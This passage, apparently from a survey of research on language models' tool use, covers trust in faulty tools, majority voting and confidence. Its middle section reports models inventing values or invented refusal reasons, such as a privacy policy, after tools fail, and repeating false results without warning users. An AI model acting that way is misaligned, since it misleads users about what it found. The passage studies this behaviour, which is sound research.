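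With plausible errors, the average adoption rate was 68.0% for search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for the code executor. The override rates were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%, respectively. For the code executor, the researchers multiplied or divided each printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
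|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, with thinking | 91.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Average of all 14 models | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

*Results with the code executor in per cent, from Yang and colleagues.*

Four of these models solve 93% to 94% of the problems alone, yet their adoption rates range from 5% to 60%, so skill at arithmetic doesn't determine whether a model will reject a false result. The average adoption rate was still 24.5% when the returned number was wrong by a factor of between 2 and about 100. On problems they could solve alone, the models adopted roughly half of the false results with the right sign, which implies that they adopted about one in six of those with the wrong sign.

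Some trust in search is reasonable. The answer to a question about a current office-holder may have changed since a model was trained, so a model that always favored its training over search results would often be wrong. This reason doesn't apply to facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" when given altered search results.

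The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 only on search. Each model adopted about half of the plausible false answers, and override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%. The researchers did not test whether these stronger models also follow a faulty code executor.

Web search can make a model's forecasts worse even when nobody tampers with the search. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast the outcomes of 150 prediction markets at five points in time. Search improved every model's overall score, but it lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. On political questions, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market's accuracy without search and did much worse with it.

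Whether a model accepts a false number also depends on how the number reaches it. In the study by Yang and colleagues, six of the models adopted 40.2% of false results from the code executor, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same output and 3.8% when it appeared as background material in the prompt. The conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the stated source of the result may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a test that pastes a false result into the prompt, as the calculator experiment did, may poorly predict how a model handles a false result from its own tool call.

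### Stating the right answer and following the tool

A model may adopt a tool's false result because it missed the error, or despite noticing it. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of the second case in the models' reasoning. When Qwen3-30B with thinking adopted a false result from the code executor, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and contained the correct value 73.0% of the time. For Qwen3-235B with thinking, these figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. Multiplying by the adoption rates shows that the smaller model wrote down the correct value but answered with the false one in about 29% of all runs with a false result, and the larger model in about 12%.

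This resembles the knowing-doing gap in tool calls, although a model that writes down the right value may not have settled on it. It may have considered several candidates and decided that the interpreter was more reliable. The GPT-5.4 models seldom mentioned a conflict with the code executor, but only summaries of their reasoning were available. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content warned the user.

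The researchers also trained probes on the activations of three open models just after the first result from the code executor. The probes separated true results from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.993. As with the probes for tool necessity, this doesn't mean that the models recognised an error. Falsifying a result can turn a whole number into a decimal, for example, and a probe could use that clue without any arithmetic.

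### Errors with and without a message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds, on longer tasks such as booking travel or managing files. Six models, a reasoning and an ordinary version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. The tool timed out, was missing, rejected a parameter name or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Kraishan dropped the trials in which the planned fault never occurred, leaving 1,694.

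Another model then read what the agent wrote after the tool result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong with the call.

The 58.8% figure may overstate how often wrong values prompted a reaction. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of cases anyway, wrong values prompted a reaction in only (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the remaining cases. Complaints are also an unreliable sign that a result is wrong. If one result in a hundred were wrong, only about 2% of complaints about results without an error message would concern a wrong one.

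The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The first result seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that thinking cut Qwen3-235B's adoption of false code results from 37.9% to 19.2%, but the two studies use different measures. Kraishan counts a fault as noticed only if the agent mentions it, and a reasoning model may do much of its noticing in hidden reasoning.

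Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the files, bookings and other data. After a wrong value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a separate run without faults, compared with 63.3% for two runs without faults. The fault changed only what the agent read, so the agent could make the right booking and still tell the user the wrong price. A benchmark that checks only the final state would miss this error.

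In those tasks, the agent could often retry the call or continue without the correct value. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, removed both options. They asked for values that exist only in fictional internal systems, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return an unusable result. An answer counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or refused for an invented reason, such as a privacy policy.

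| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, marked as an error | 0.0 |
| Value cut off | 3.5 |
| Empty result | 8.1 |
| Required field missing | 14.0 |
| Out-of-date information | 18.6 |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3 |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3 |

*Dishonest answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash in per cent, with a prompt telling it to rely on the tool's value, from Sethi and colleagues.*

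All the results below the first row came with the status "ok". The difference from explicit errors is too large to be luck, since the model gave no dishonest answers in the 172 cases where the tool reported an error. But some answers counted as dishonest are fairly harmless. For example, repeating the unreadable characters as the account balance counts as fabrication, although the user can see that something is wrong. The 45.3% for redacted values may include many such answers.

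These findings suggest having the surrounding software turn empty, redacted or malformed results into explicit errors before the model reads them. This would not help with a plausible false number, because the software can't recognise one by its format.

Asking models to check results has had mixed success. In Kraishan's study, telling two Claude models to check whether each result was as expected did not change how often they noticed wrong values. When Yang and colleagues told models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the models adopted false code results 30.4% of the time, down from 40.2%, and their accuracy with true results did not change.

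Sethi and colleagues had more success with an instruction to write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before each answer. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every tool result in their benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The instruction also needs a test on usable tool results, to see how many the model would wrongly reject.

### What remains after rejecting a result

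A model that detects every false tool result still has to answer the question. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured how good that answer would be. They kept the prompt and the available actions the same and varied only whether the tool returned true information, false information or nothing.

| Model and task | True results | No results | False results | Break-even error rate |
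|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA with search | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA with search | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA with search | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |

*Accuracy in per cent for mathematics and overlap with the correct answer for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, from Zhang and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their scores.*

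In every case, models did worse with false results than with no results. The last column estimates how often a tool could be wrong before the model would do better without it, assuming that the tool is either right or wrong for a whole problem and that calls cost nothing. The estimate is the gain from true results divided by the gap between true and false results. GPT-4o can answer many of the questions alone, so it should give up a search tool that misleads it on more than about a fifth of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B can answer almost none of them alone, so it should keep using the same tool even if the tool is usually wrong.

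These figures apply when the falsehoods persist. When only the first search returned misleading text and later ones worked normally, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, not far below the 44.8 it scored when all the results were true.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a filter. The software drew two results for each search and passed one on only if the two were similar enough. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the filter let no false results through, but it raised the model's score by only 0.5 points when 30% of results were false and 5.9 points when 70% were. With the filter, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 1.7 and 4.8 points at the same two rates.

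One reason is that the filter also rejected many true results. When 30% of results were false, it accepted 51% of all results, close to the 49% expected if it accepted a result only when both draws were true (0.7²). The other reason is that the model often had no good alternative to a rejected result. On the 73 questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer from memory, the filter raised its success rate by 27 points when 70% of results were false. On the other 227, it made almost no difference.

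Repeating a tool call and comparing the results also reveals a fault only if the fault varies between calls. The faulty calculator in the mathematics test always returned the same false value for the same expression, so repeating the call would not have exposed the error. Rearranging the calculation or working out part of it in words would be a better check.

### Rechecking correct code

Models can also rely too little on a tool. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a Python interpreter. The model often redid a calculation in words after Python had already done it correctly, which they call code result distrust. It also tended to do long calculations in words first and use code only to confirm them.

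The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at these points and inserted hints, one of which said that it did not need to doubt Python's calculations. In one competition problem, the hints saved about 5,000 tokens and the model still got the right answer. The researchers then trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, one on examples with these targeted hints and one on examples that only encouraged it to use code. On the 2024 AIME problems, the first model scored 76.7% and the second 77.3%, but the first used 40% to 50% fewer tokens. The hints discouraged both habits, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from less rechecking alone.

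Li and colleagues told the model to stop rechecking Python's arithmetic but to keep checking the logic of its own programs. This is sensible because a working interpreter hardly ever gets a product wrong, while a model often writes the wrong program. A model that repeats the multiplication may still overlook a digit it copied incorrectly.

### True results that don't settle the question

A program can also return a true result that doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest value of an expression over all positive numbers. A program can try thousands of numbers and print the smallest value it finds, but this doesn't show that no other number gives a smaller one. If the printed value is right, grading only the final answer won't reveal that the proof is missing.

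*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) examines seven models' solutions to 1,000 competition problems for such gaps. Code is useful for these problems but not sufficient to solve them. The researchers' employer, Megagon Labs, reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted the study. Access to a code interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%.

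The researchers then assessed the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. Solutions written with the interpreter left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2% without it. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the reasoning written without the interpreter in 52.4% of comparisons. A model trained to grade individual steps gave average scores of 71.1% with the interpreter and 76.7% without it.

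These differences are small and inconsistent. The judge preferred the solutions with code for Claude Opus 4, by 58.6% to 41.3%, and slightly preferred them for o4-mini. The difference in missing steps may be partly because the interpreter lets a model solve harder problems, whose solutions then enter the average. Reasoning also looked worse when a model made more tool calls, but harder problems could explain that too. The results do support the narrower point that a model may use code to get a correct answer without explaining why it is correct. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues checked some of the most suspicious solutions by hand and found that about 55% of them relied on the tool in this way.

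### Confidence after search and after code

If a model judged tool results well, its confidence would fall when a tool had misled it. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how tools affect the confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model answered the same questions without tools, with tools, and again after being trained to use them. They took the questions it got wrong in all three conditions and averaged its stated confidence in those answers.

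| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

*Average confidence in wrong answers, from Xuan and colleagues. Lower is better.*

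Agents were more confident in their wrong answers when they used search and less confident when they used code. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns some text, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. This fits the finding that agents react much more to explicit errors than to wrong values.

The type of tool may not be the whole cause, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. To separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, researchers would have to give the model both tools on the same questions. Code also made the model only modestly less confident when it was wrong, and a confidence of 0.868 in answers that are all wrong is still extreme. Without training, access to code cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%. After training, the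 model's confidence on that set was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.49).

### How far to trust a result

How much a model should trust a tool depends on how often each of them is wrong. Suppose a model works out an answer in words, runs a program and gets a different number. Let b be the chance, before the disagreement, that the interpreter is broken, and let m be the model's own error rate on such problems. Assume that a broken interpreter always returns a false value, that the value never happens to match the model's answer, and that the program itself is correct. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the interpreter is broken, given the disagreement, is

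b / [b + (1 − b)·m].

The first term in the denominator covers disagreements caused by a broken interpreter, and the second covers those caused by the model's own mistakes.

| Model's own error rate | 1% of interpreters broken | 10% of interpreters broken |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 27% |
| 7% | 13% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |

*Chance that the interpreter is broken after one disagreement.*

Under these assumptions, the model's answer is more likely to be right than the interpreter's only if b is greater than m. A model that gets 7% of such problems wrong and expects 1% of interpreters to be broken should therefore follow the interpreter if it knows only that the two answers differ.

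The override rates therefore don't necessarily show overtrust. GPT-5.4 mini gets about 7% of the arithmetic problems in that test wrong by itself, and real interpreters are very rarely broken, so following the tool against its own correct answer may be a reasonable bet that fails only because the researchers falsified the result. Overtrust is clearer when the model has more evidence than the disagreement itself. If a model gets the sign wrong only once in a thousand problems, an unexpected minus sign is strong evidence of a faulty tool. Even if only half of broken interpreters reverse signs, the chance that this one is broken is then about 83%.

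Evidence also builds up over several problems. With b at 1% and m at 7%, one disagreement raises the chance of a broken interpreter to 13%, a second on a different problem raises it to 67%, and a third to 97%. These figures assume that the model's mistakes on the three problems are independent, so the model would learn much less from repeating the same problem. A quicker test is to run a calculation whose answer the model already knows. If its error rate on that calculation is 0.1%, a single disagreement raises the chance to 91%. A correct result rules out a broken interpreter only if the fault would affect every calculation.

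Yang and colleagues attached reliability scores to false search results and told six models to take the scores into account. The models adopted 71.5% of the false answers when the score was 0.10, meaning the result should usually be wrong, and 73.7% when it was 0.95, meaning it should usually be right.

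## Using agreement among repeated answers

A user who cannot check an answer directly can have the model solve the problem several times and compare the results. The user can then choose an answer by majority vote and use the level of agreement to estimate how likely it is to be right.

### How majority voting works

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed voting over repeated runs, which they called self-consistency. The software sends the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature above 0, so that the chains of thought differ. It takes only the final answer from each run, treats equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, and returns the most common answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 40 runs per problem raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

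Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one in 60% of its runs. With five independent runs, the vote is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10·0.6³·0.4² + 5·0.6⁴·0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of independent runs, a majority vote over five runs is correct 68% of the time. If the model is right in only 40% of its runs, the vote is correct 32% of the time. With 25 runs, the figures are 85% and 15%. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy stays at 50% however many votes there are, even though voting changes the chance of success on every question.

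Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model answers a numerical question correctly 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong number twice, two right answers out of five are enough to win the vote. With five-way ties settled at random, the vote is right 71% of the time, compared with 32% if all the wrong answers were the same. As the number of runs grows, the vote settles on the most common answer, so the right answer only has to be more common than each single wrong one. A right answer that appears in 30% of runs wins if every wrong answer appears in fewer than 30%, and loses if one of them appears in 35%.

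*When Self-Consistency Backfires* found both effects on the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 runs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama 3 8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting lowered Qwen's chance by 47 points on one question, where the right answer must have appeared in at least 47% of runs and still usually lost the vote. It raised Qwen's chance by 66 points on another, where the right answer usually won despite appearing in at most 34% of runs.

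### How often wrong answers coincide

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how much wrong answers scatter. Two Qwen3 models solved each problem eight times with their reasoning mode on and eight times with it off. The collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If n runs are wrong and n_a of them give the answer a, it is

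C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Four wrong runs that split three to one give (3·2 + 0)/(4·3), or 0.5.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

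*Collision index on four of the five benchmarks, from Althoubi.*

Guesses spread evenly over the three wrong options on GPQA would give an index of 0.33, so these models' mistakes cluster on particular options even without reasoning. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. This might have happened only because reasoning removed the easy problems, where errors are more scattered, from the set of failures. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that each mode had got wrong at least twice, and the index still rose in all nine cases with enough data.

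More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which voting can fail. It cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight runs instead of using one added 1.1 points for four reasoning models, which scored about 95% with one run, and 3.5 points for four other models, which scored between 84% and 90%. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors made with one run. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also found that the gains from voting with modern models level off early and sometimes reverse, while token use grows in proportion to the number of runs.

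Runs can also make the same error because they receive the same input. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a model answered financial questions five times from the same retrieved passages. Its runs agreed 55% of the time when the passages were correct. When the researchers put false values into the passages, agreement was 59% and accuracy fell to zero. A silent tool failure would mislead a vote in the same way if every run received the same false result.

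### Agreement as a measure of confidence

If nine runs out of ten give the same answer, agreement is 0.9. On MATH-500, agreement over eight runs separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 for the Qwen3 models that Althoubi tested. On the other four benchmarks together, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89. Few of the stated forecasts described earlier did as well.

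*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found worse results on harder questions. The study used 265,000 answers that 53 members of a university course had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question.

| Model on GPQA Diamond | Average agreement | Vote right | Questions with agreement of 0.8 or more | Vote wrong on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
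| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

*Agreement over 50 runs and accuracy of the majority answer, from Ding.*

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers across repeated runs but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. The course members wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore reran 48 questions with a fixed prompt and known versions, and again found higher agreement for GPT-4.1 at the same accuracy. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options, since a model that favours option B will keep choosing it even when it has no other basis for an answer. According to Althoubi, shuffling the options in Ding's study cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

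Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any measure of confidence can predict correctness, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates this limit for Gemma 3 12B, which got 38.6% of GPQA right where guessing would give 25%. If the model knows some answers and guesses evenly on the rest, it knows about 18% of them, and 53% of its right answers are luck. No signal from the model could then have an AUROC above about 0.74. Agreement reached 0.61, which is weak, though less so against a maximum of 0.74 than against a perfect score of 1.

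Agreement depends on the temperature too. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each question from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. In most tests they limited the output to three tokens, so the models answered without reasoning. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79% of the questions and right on 73% of those. At 1.0 it was consistent on only 50%, but right on 86% of those. Near temperature 0, almost every model repeats its answers whether or not they are right, so a threshold for trusting agreement applies only at the temperature where it was tested.

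### Consistent errors

Llama 3.3 70B gave consistent answers on 98% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3. It was right on 80% of all questions and consistently wrong on 18%, so repeated runs would have exposed very few of its errors.

Newer models show the same pattern. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. It compared the answer to each question with the answers to three variants, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a version with reordered options. This measures consistency under changes of wording, which is usually a harder test than repeating the prompt. By the paper's counts, 5.8% of the answers were wrong where consistency was at least 0.8, against 34% where it was lower. But the consistent group contained nine in ten answers and 60% of all the errors. In 77.7% of those errors, the model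 had given the same wrong answer to every variant.

A second model helped less than one might hope. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they had in common, whereas independent mistakes would have produced only about 45 shared errors of any kind. Some of the excess is expected because some questions are hard for every model. A mistake in the answer key would also appear as a consistent error.

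Models can be consistently wrong because sampling changes their reasoning but not their knowledge. A model that lacks a fact, has learned something false or misreads the question is likely to make the same mistake in the next run. Zhou and colleagues give an extreme example from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The task was to find the product of eight numbers, d₁ to d₈, in a problem about braid groups, which describe ways of interweaving strands. GPT-5 answered 362,880 with all six methods, but the correct answer was 2,490,840,000.

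In every run, GPT-5 wrongly assumed that d_n = n + 1, then correctly multiplied 2 × 3 × … × 9 to get 362,880. Answering directly used 5,300 tokens, while the plan-and-execute method used 103,000 tokens and 15 tool calls. The six methods used nearly 295,000 tokens in total, and a vote among them would have been unanimous for the wrong number.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and semantic entropy

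Ding compared agreement with two other signals on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with whether the vote was right, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The sample is too small to rank the three signals, and stated confidence was usable on only 39 of the questions.

Probabilities at the answer token measure something narrower than agreement does. The chance that a model gives the answer a is

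P(a) = Σ P(z)·P(a | z),

summed over every chain of thought z it might write. Repeated runs estimate the whole sum. The token probability gives only P(a | z) for the one chain in that run, and once a chain has concluded that the answer is B, the letter B is nearly certain to follow. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured this in Qwen2.5-7B. Even in runs that contradicted the most common answer, the model typically favoured its own letter over the next option by odds of more than 700 million to one. Right answers had somewhat larger leads when the study pooled all questions. Among runs of the same question, where a vote would need the information, it found no detectable difference.

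Semantic entropy measures disagreement among free-text answers. The software groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates −Σ p_g ln p_g, where p_g is the share of answers in group g. Five matching answers give 0, and a split of three, one and one gives 0.95. A high value suggests uncertainty, but repeating the same answer every time gives 0 whether that answer is right or wrong. Althoubi cites a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues drew 15 answers per question. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between runs with an AUROC of 0.88, but for errors that every run repeated, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

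Researchers have also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to confident runs. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) weights each vote in proportion to the model's token-level confidence in that run, and can first filter out all but the most confident runs, such as the top 10%. Althoubi tested seven ways of using confidence in the vote on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight runs per problem. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote, and the confidence-based and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases.

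That test did not cover discarding runs, and eight runs leave few to discard. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 runs per question and found that methods in the style of *Deep Think with Confidence* usually changed the vote only slightly. Keeping the top 10% of 128 runs leaves about 13 votes, compared with 51 of 512 in the original experiments. Filtering may still help someone who can do hundreds of runs per question.

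### Merging answers from different methods

A vote can also combine answers from different methods, which may make different mistakes. On the question about the Polish actor, three of GPT-5's methods found the right name, Wojciech, while the other three produced Andrzej, Bartek and Piotr. The right answer would have won with half the votes. On another of Zhou and colleagues' questions, about the world's second-largest rice producer in 2023, four methods answered India and two gave the correct answer, China. One of the four had made ten tool calls and found conflicting evidence, but kept its original answer. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often a vote succeeds or fails.

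*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* reports results for whole benchmarks. The researchers merged the answers from their four strategy prompts by majority vote, or by picking the answer whose text had the highest token probabilities or the lowest average entropy (the least uncertainty about each next token). They also used a verifier, the small reasoning model R1-Distill, which read each solution in chunks of about 100 words and judged whether the reasoning was correct so far.

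| Way of choosing the answer | Phi-4, TruthQuest | Phi-4, ZebraLogic | R1-Distill, TruthQuest | Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single prompt | 49.0 | 27.3 | 63.4 | 32.0 |
| Majority vote | 54.9 | 27.9 | 68.4 | 32.0 |
| Highest probability | 48.4 | 26.5 | 64.7 | 34.3 |
| Lowest entropy | 48.8 | 27.1 | 67.0 | 34.4 |
| Verifier | 46.9 | 28.2 | 74.1 | 33.4 |
| Vote, ties broken by probability | 57.3 | 28.2 | 69.7 | 32.9 |
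| Vote, ties broken by verifier | 55.8 | 28.3 | 72.6 | 32.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*.*

Voting added 5 to 6 points on TruthQuest, where each puzzle has 8 to 64 possible answers and mistakes can be spread across many of them. It added almost nothing on ZebraLogic, where the models solved most of the small puzzles and few of the large ones, whichever prompt they used. The verifier did best when R1-Distill judged its own solutions to TruthQuest. When it judged Phi-4's solutions, it did worse than the best single prompt. R1-Distill solves 63% of these puzzles itself, so someone with both models would do better to ask R1-Distill for the answer than to have it check Phi-4's.

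These gains may have little to do with the strategies, because running one prompt four times also gives four answers to vote on. The researchers ran a control that drew four answers per question with a prompt that named no strategy, but they show the merged results only in an appendix chart, without an overall accuracy. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the 54.9% reflects different ways of reasoning or just more votes.

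### When text and code agree

If two runs are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and two wrong answers coincide with probability c, the chance that an agreed answer is right is

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)·c],

assuming that the runs fail independently. Two text runs may make the same slip, such as losing the same carry in a multiplication. An interpreter doesn't lose carries, and a bug in a program is unlikely to produce the number that a slip in written arithmetic would. So c should be lower for text and code than for two runs of the same method.

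That advantage disappears when the error comes before the calculation. Suppose a hotel charges for each day from 3 May to 10 May, including both dates. If the model takes this to be 10 − 3 = 7 days instead of 8, it will make the same mistake in words and in Python, even though the interpreter subtracts correctly.

The table uses the earlier success rates of 70% for text and 85% for code. It assumes that two independent wrong answers match 50% of the time within a method and 5% of the time between text and code. The 50% figure is close to the collision index for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on MATH-500. In the last column, every run misreads the same 10% of problems in the same way, with overall success rates unchanged.

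| Runs that agree | No shared misreading | 10% of problems misread by every run |
|---|---|---|
| Text and text | 91.6% | 81.7% |
| Code and code | 98.5% | 88.8% |
| Text and code | 99.6% | 86.8% |

*Chance that an agreed answer is right, in an invented example.*

If runs never misread the problem in the same way, agreement between text and code is the best evidence that an answer is correct. Two agreeing code runs come close because code is more accurate to begin with, and they become slightly better evidence than text and code when misreadings are shared. Most of the remaining errors then come from those misreadings, which changing the method does not expose. Rewording the problem or checking the result against the problem's original conditions would be a better test.

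The 5% is an assumption, since none of these studies measured how often text and code give the same wrong answer. Running each method twice on every problem would be enough to measure this. A researcher could then compare how accurate the answers are when two text runs agree, when two code runs agree, and when a text run agrees with a code run.

### What a vote costs

Voting multiplies the resources a method uses by the number of runs, so it should be compared with switching to a better method. In the earlier example, a right answer earns 100 points, each text run subtracts 1 and each code run subtracts 5, so one code run earns an average of 80 points. The value of voting over five text runs depends on why text runs succeed 70% of the time.

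| How text reaches 70% | Vote right | Score after 5 points for five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same seven problems in ten | 70% | 65 |
| 70% on every problem, always the same wrong answer | 83.7% | 78.7 |
| 70% on every problem, wrong answers all different | 97.5% | 92.5 |

*The value of voting over five text runs, when one code run is worth 80.*

Success rates alone are therefore not enough to decide whether to vote. The decision also depends on whether repeated runs fail on the same problems and whether they give the same wrong answers.

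Voting can stop once three of five answers match, because the remaining runs cannot change the result. In the second row of the table, voting this way takes 3.9 runs on average and raises the score to 79.8, almost level with code. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested a looser rule, which accepted the leading answer if at least six of the first eight runs gave it and otherwise continued to 64. Qwen averaged 40 runs per question and Llama 46, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the full vote. Accuracy didn't improve, because the rule also stopped on questions where the early runs agreed on a wrong answer.

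### What a single run can know

During a run, a model has access to its own chain of thought but not to other runs. That reasoning may look convincing whether or not other runs would reach the same answer. To use agreement, the model has to predict how consistent its answers would be or have the software sample again.

A good forecast of a model's success rate isn't enough to predict whether a vote among its answers could find the right one. If the model succeeds in 10% of its runs, a vote could find the right answer when the failed runs give many different answers, but not when they all give the same one.

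The closest test of such predictions is the ethical dilemma task from *Me, Myself, and π*, but the models forecast only the average of ten judgements. An average of 50% can mean that all ten runs were undecided, or that five firmly chose one action and five the other. Researchers could test these predictions directly by asking a model how many of ten runs will give its most common answer, then running it ten times. A second model should make the same forecast about the first, to check whether the first has privileged self-knowledge. The test needs no answer key, so researchers could use it on any problem whose answers they can compare.

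*When Self-Consistency Backfires* describes a 2026 experiment by Iwase and colleagues, who cut off reasoning models' chains of thought partway and had the models write the rest again. Runs with right answers returned to the same answer more often than runs with wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.80. However, a mistake made before the cut may well carry over into every continuation.

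## Training or building a better chooser

Someone whose model picks methods badly can change its instructions, override its choice with a probe, fine-tune it on examples of good choices, or train it by reinforcement learning. Each takes more work than the one before and changes the model more deeply.

### Changing the instructions

An instruction needs no training signal because it changes only the text the model reads. Telling models to use tools sparingly has mostly changed how often they call tools, rather than whether they call them on the right problems. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) gave two agent systems built on GPT models 50 school mathematics questions that needed no tools, and told them to use tools only when necessary. Both still made unnecessary calls and took about ten times as long as GPT alone. One of them, AgentGPT, called a code-writing tool after it had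 already produced the answer.

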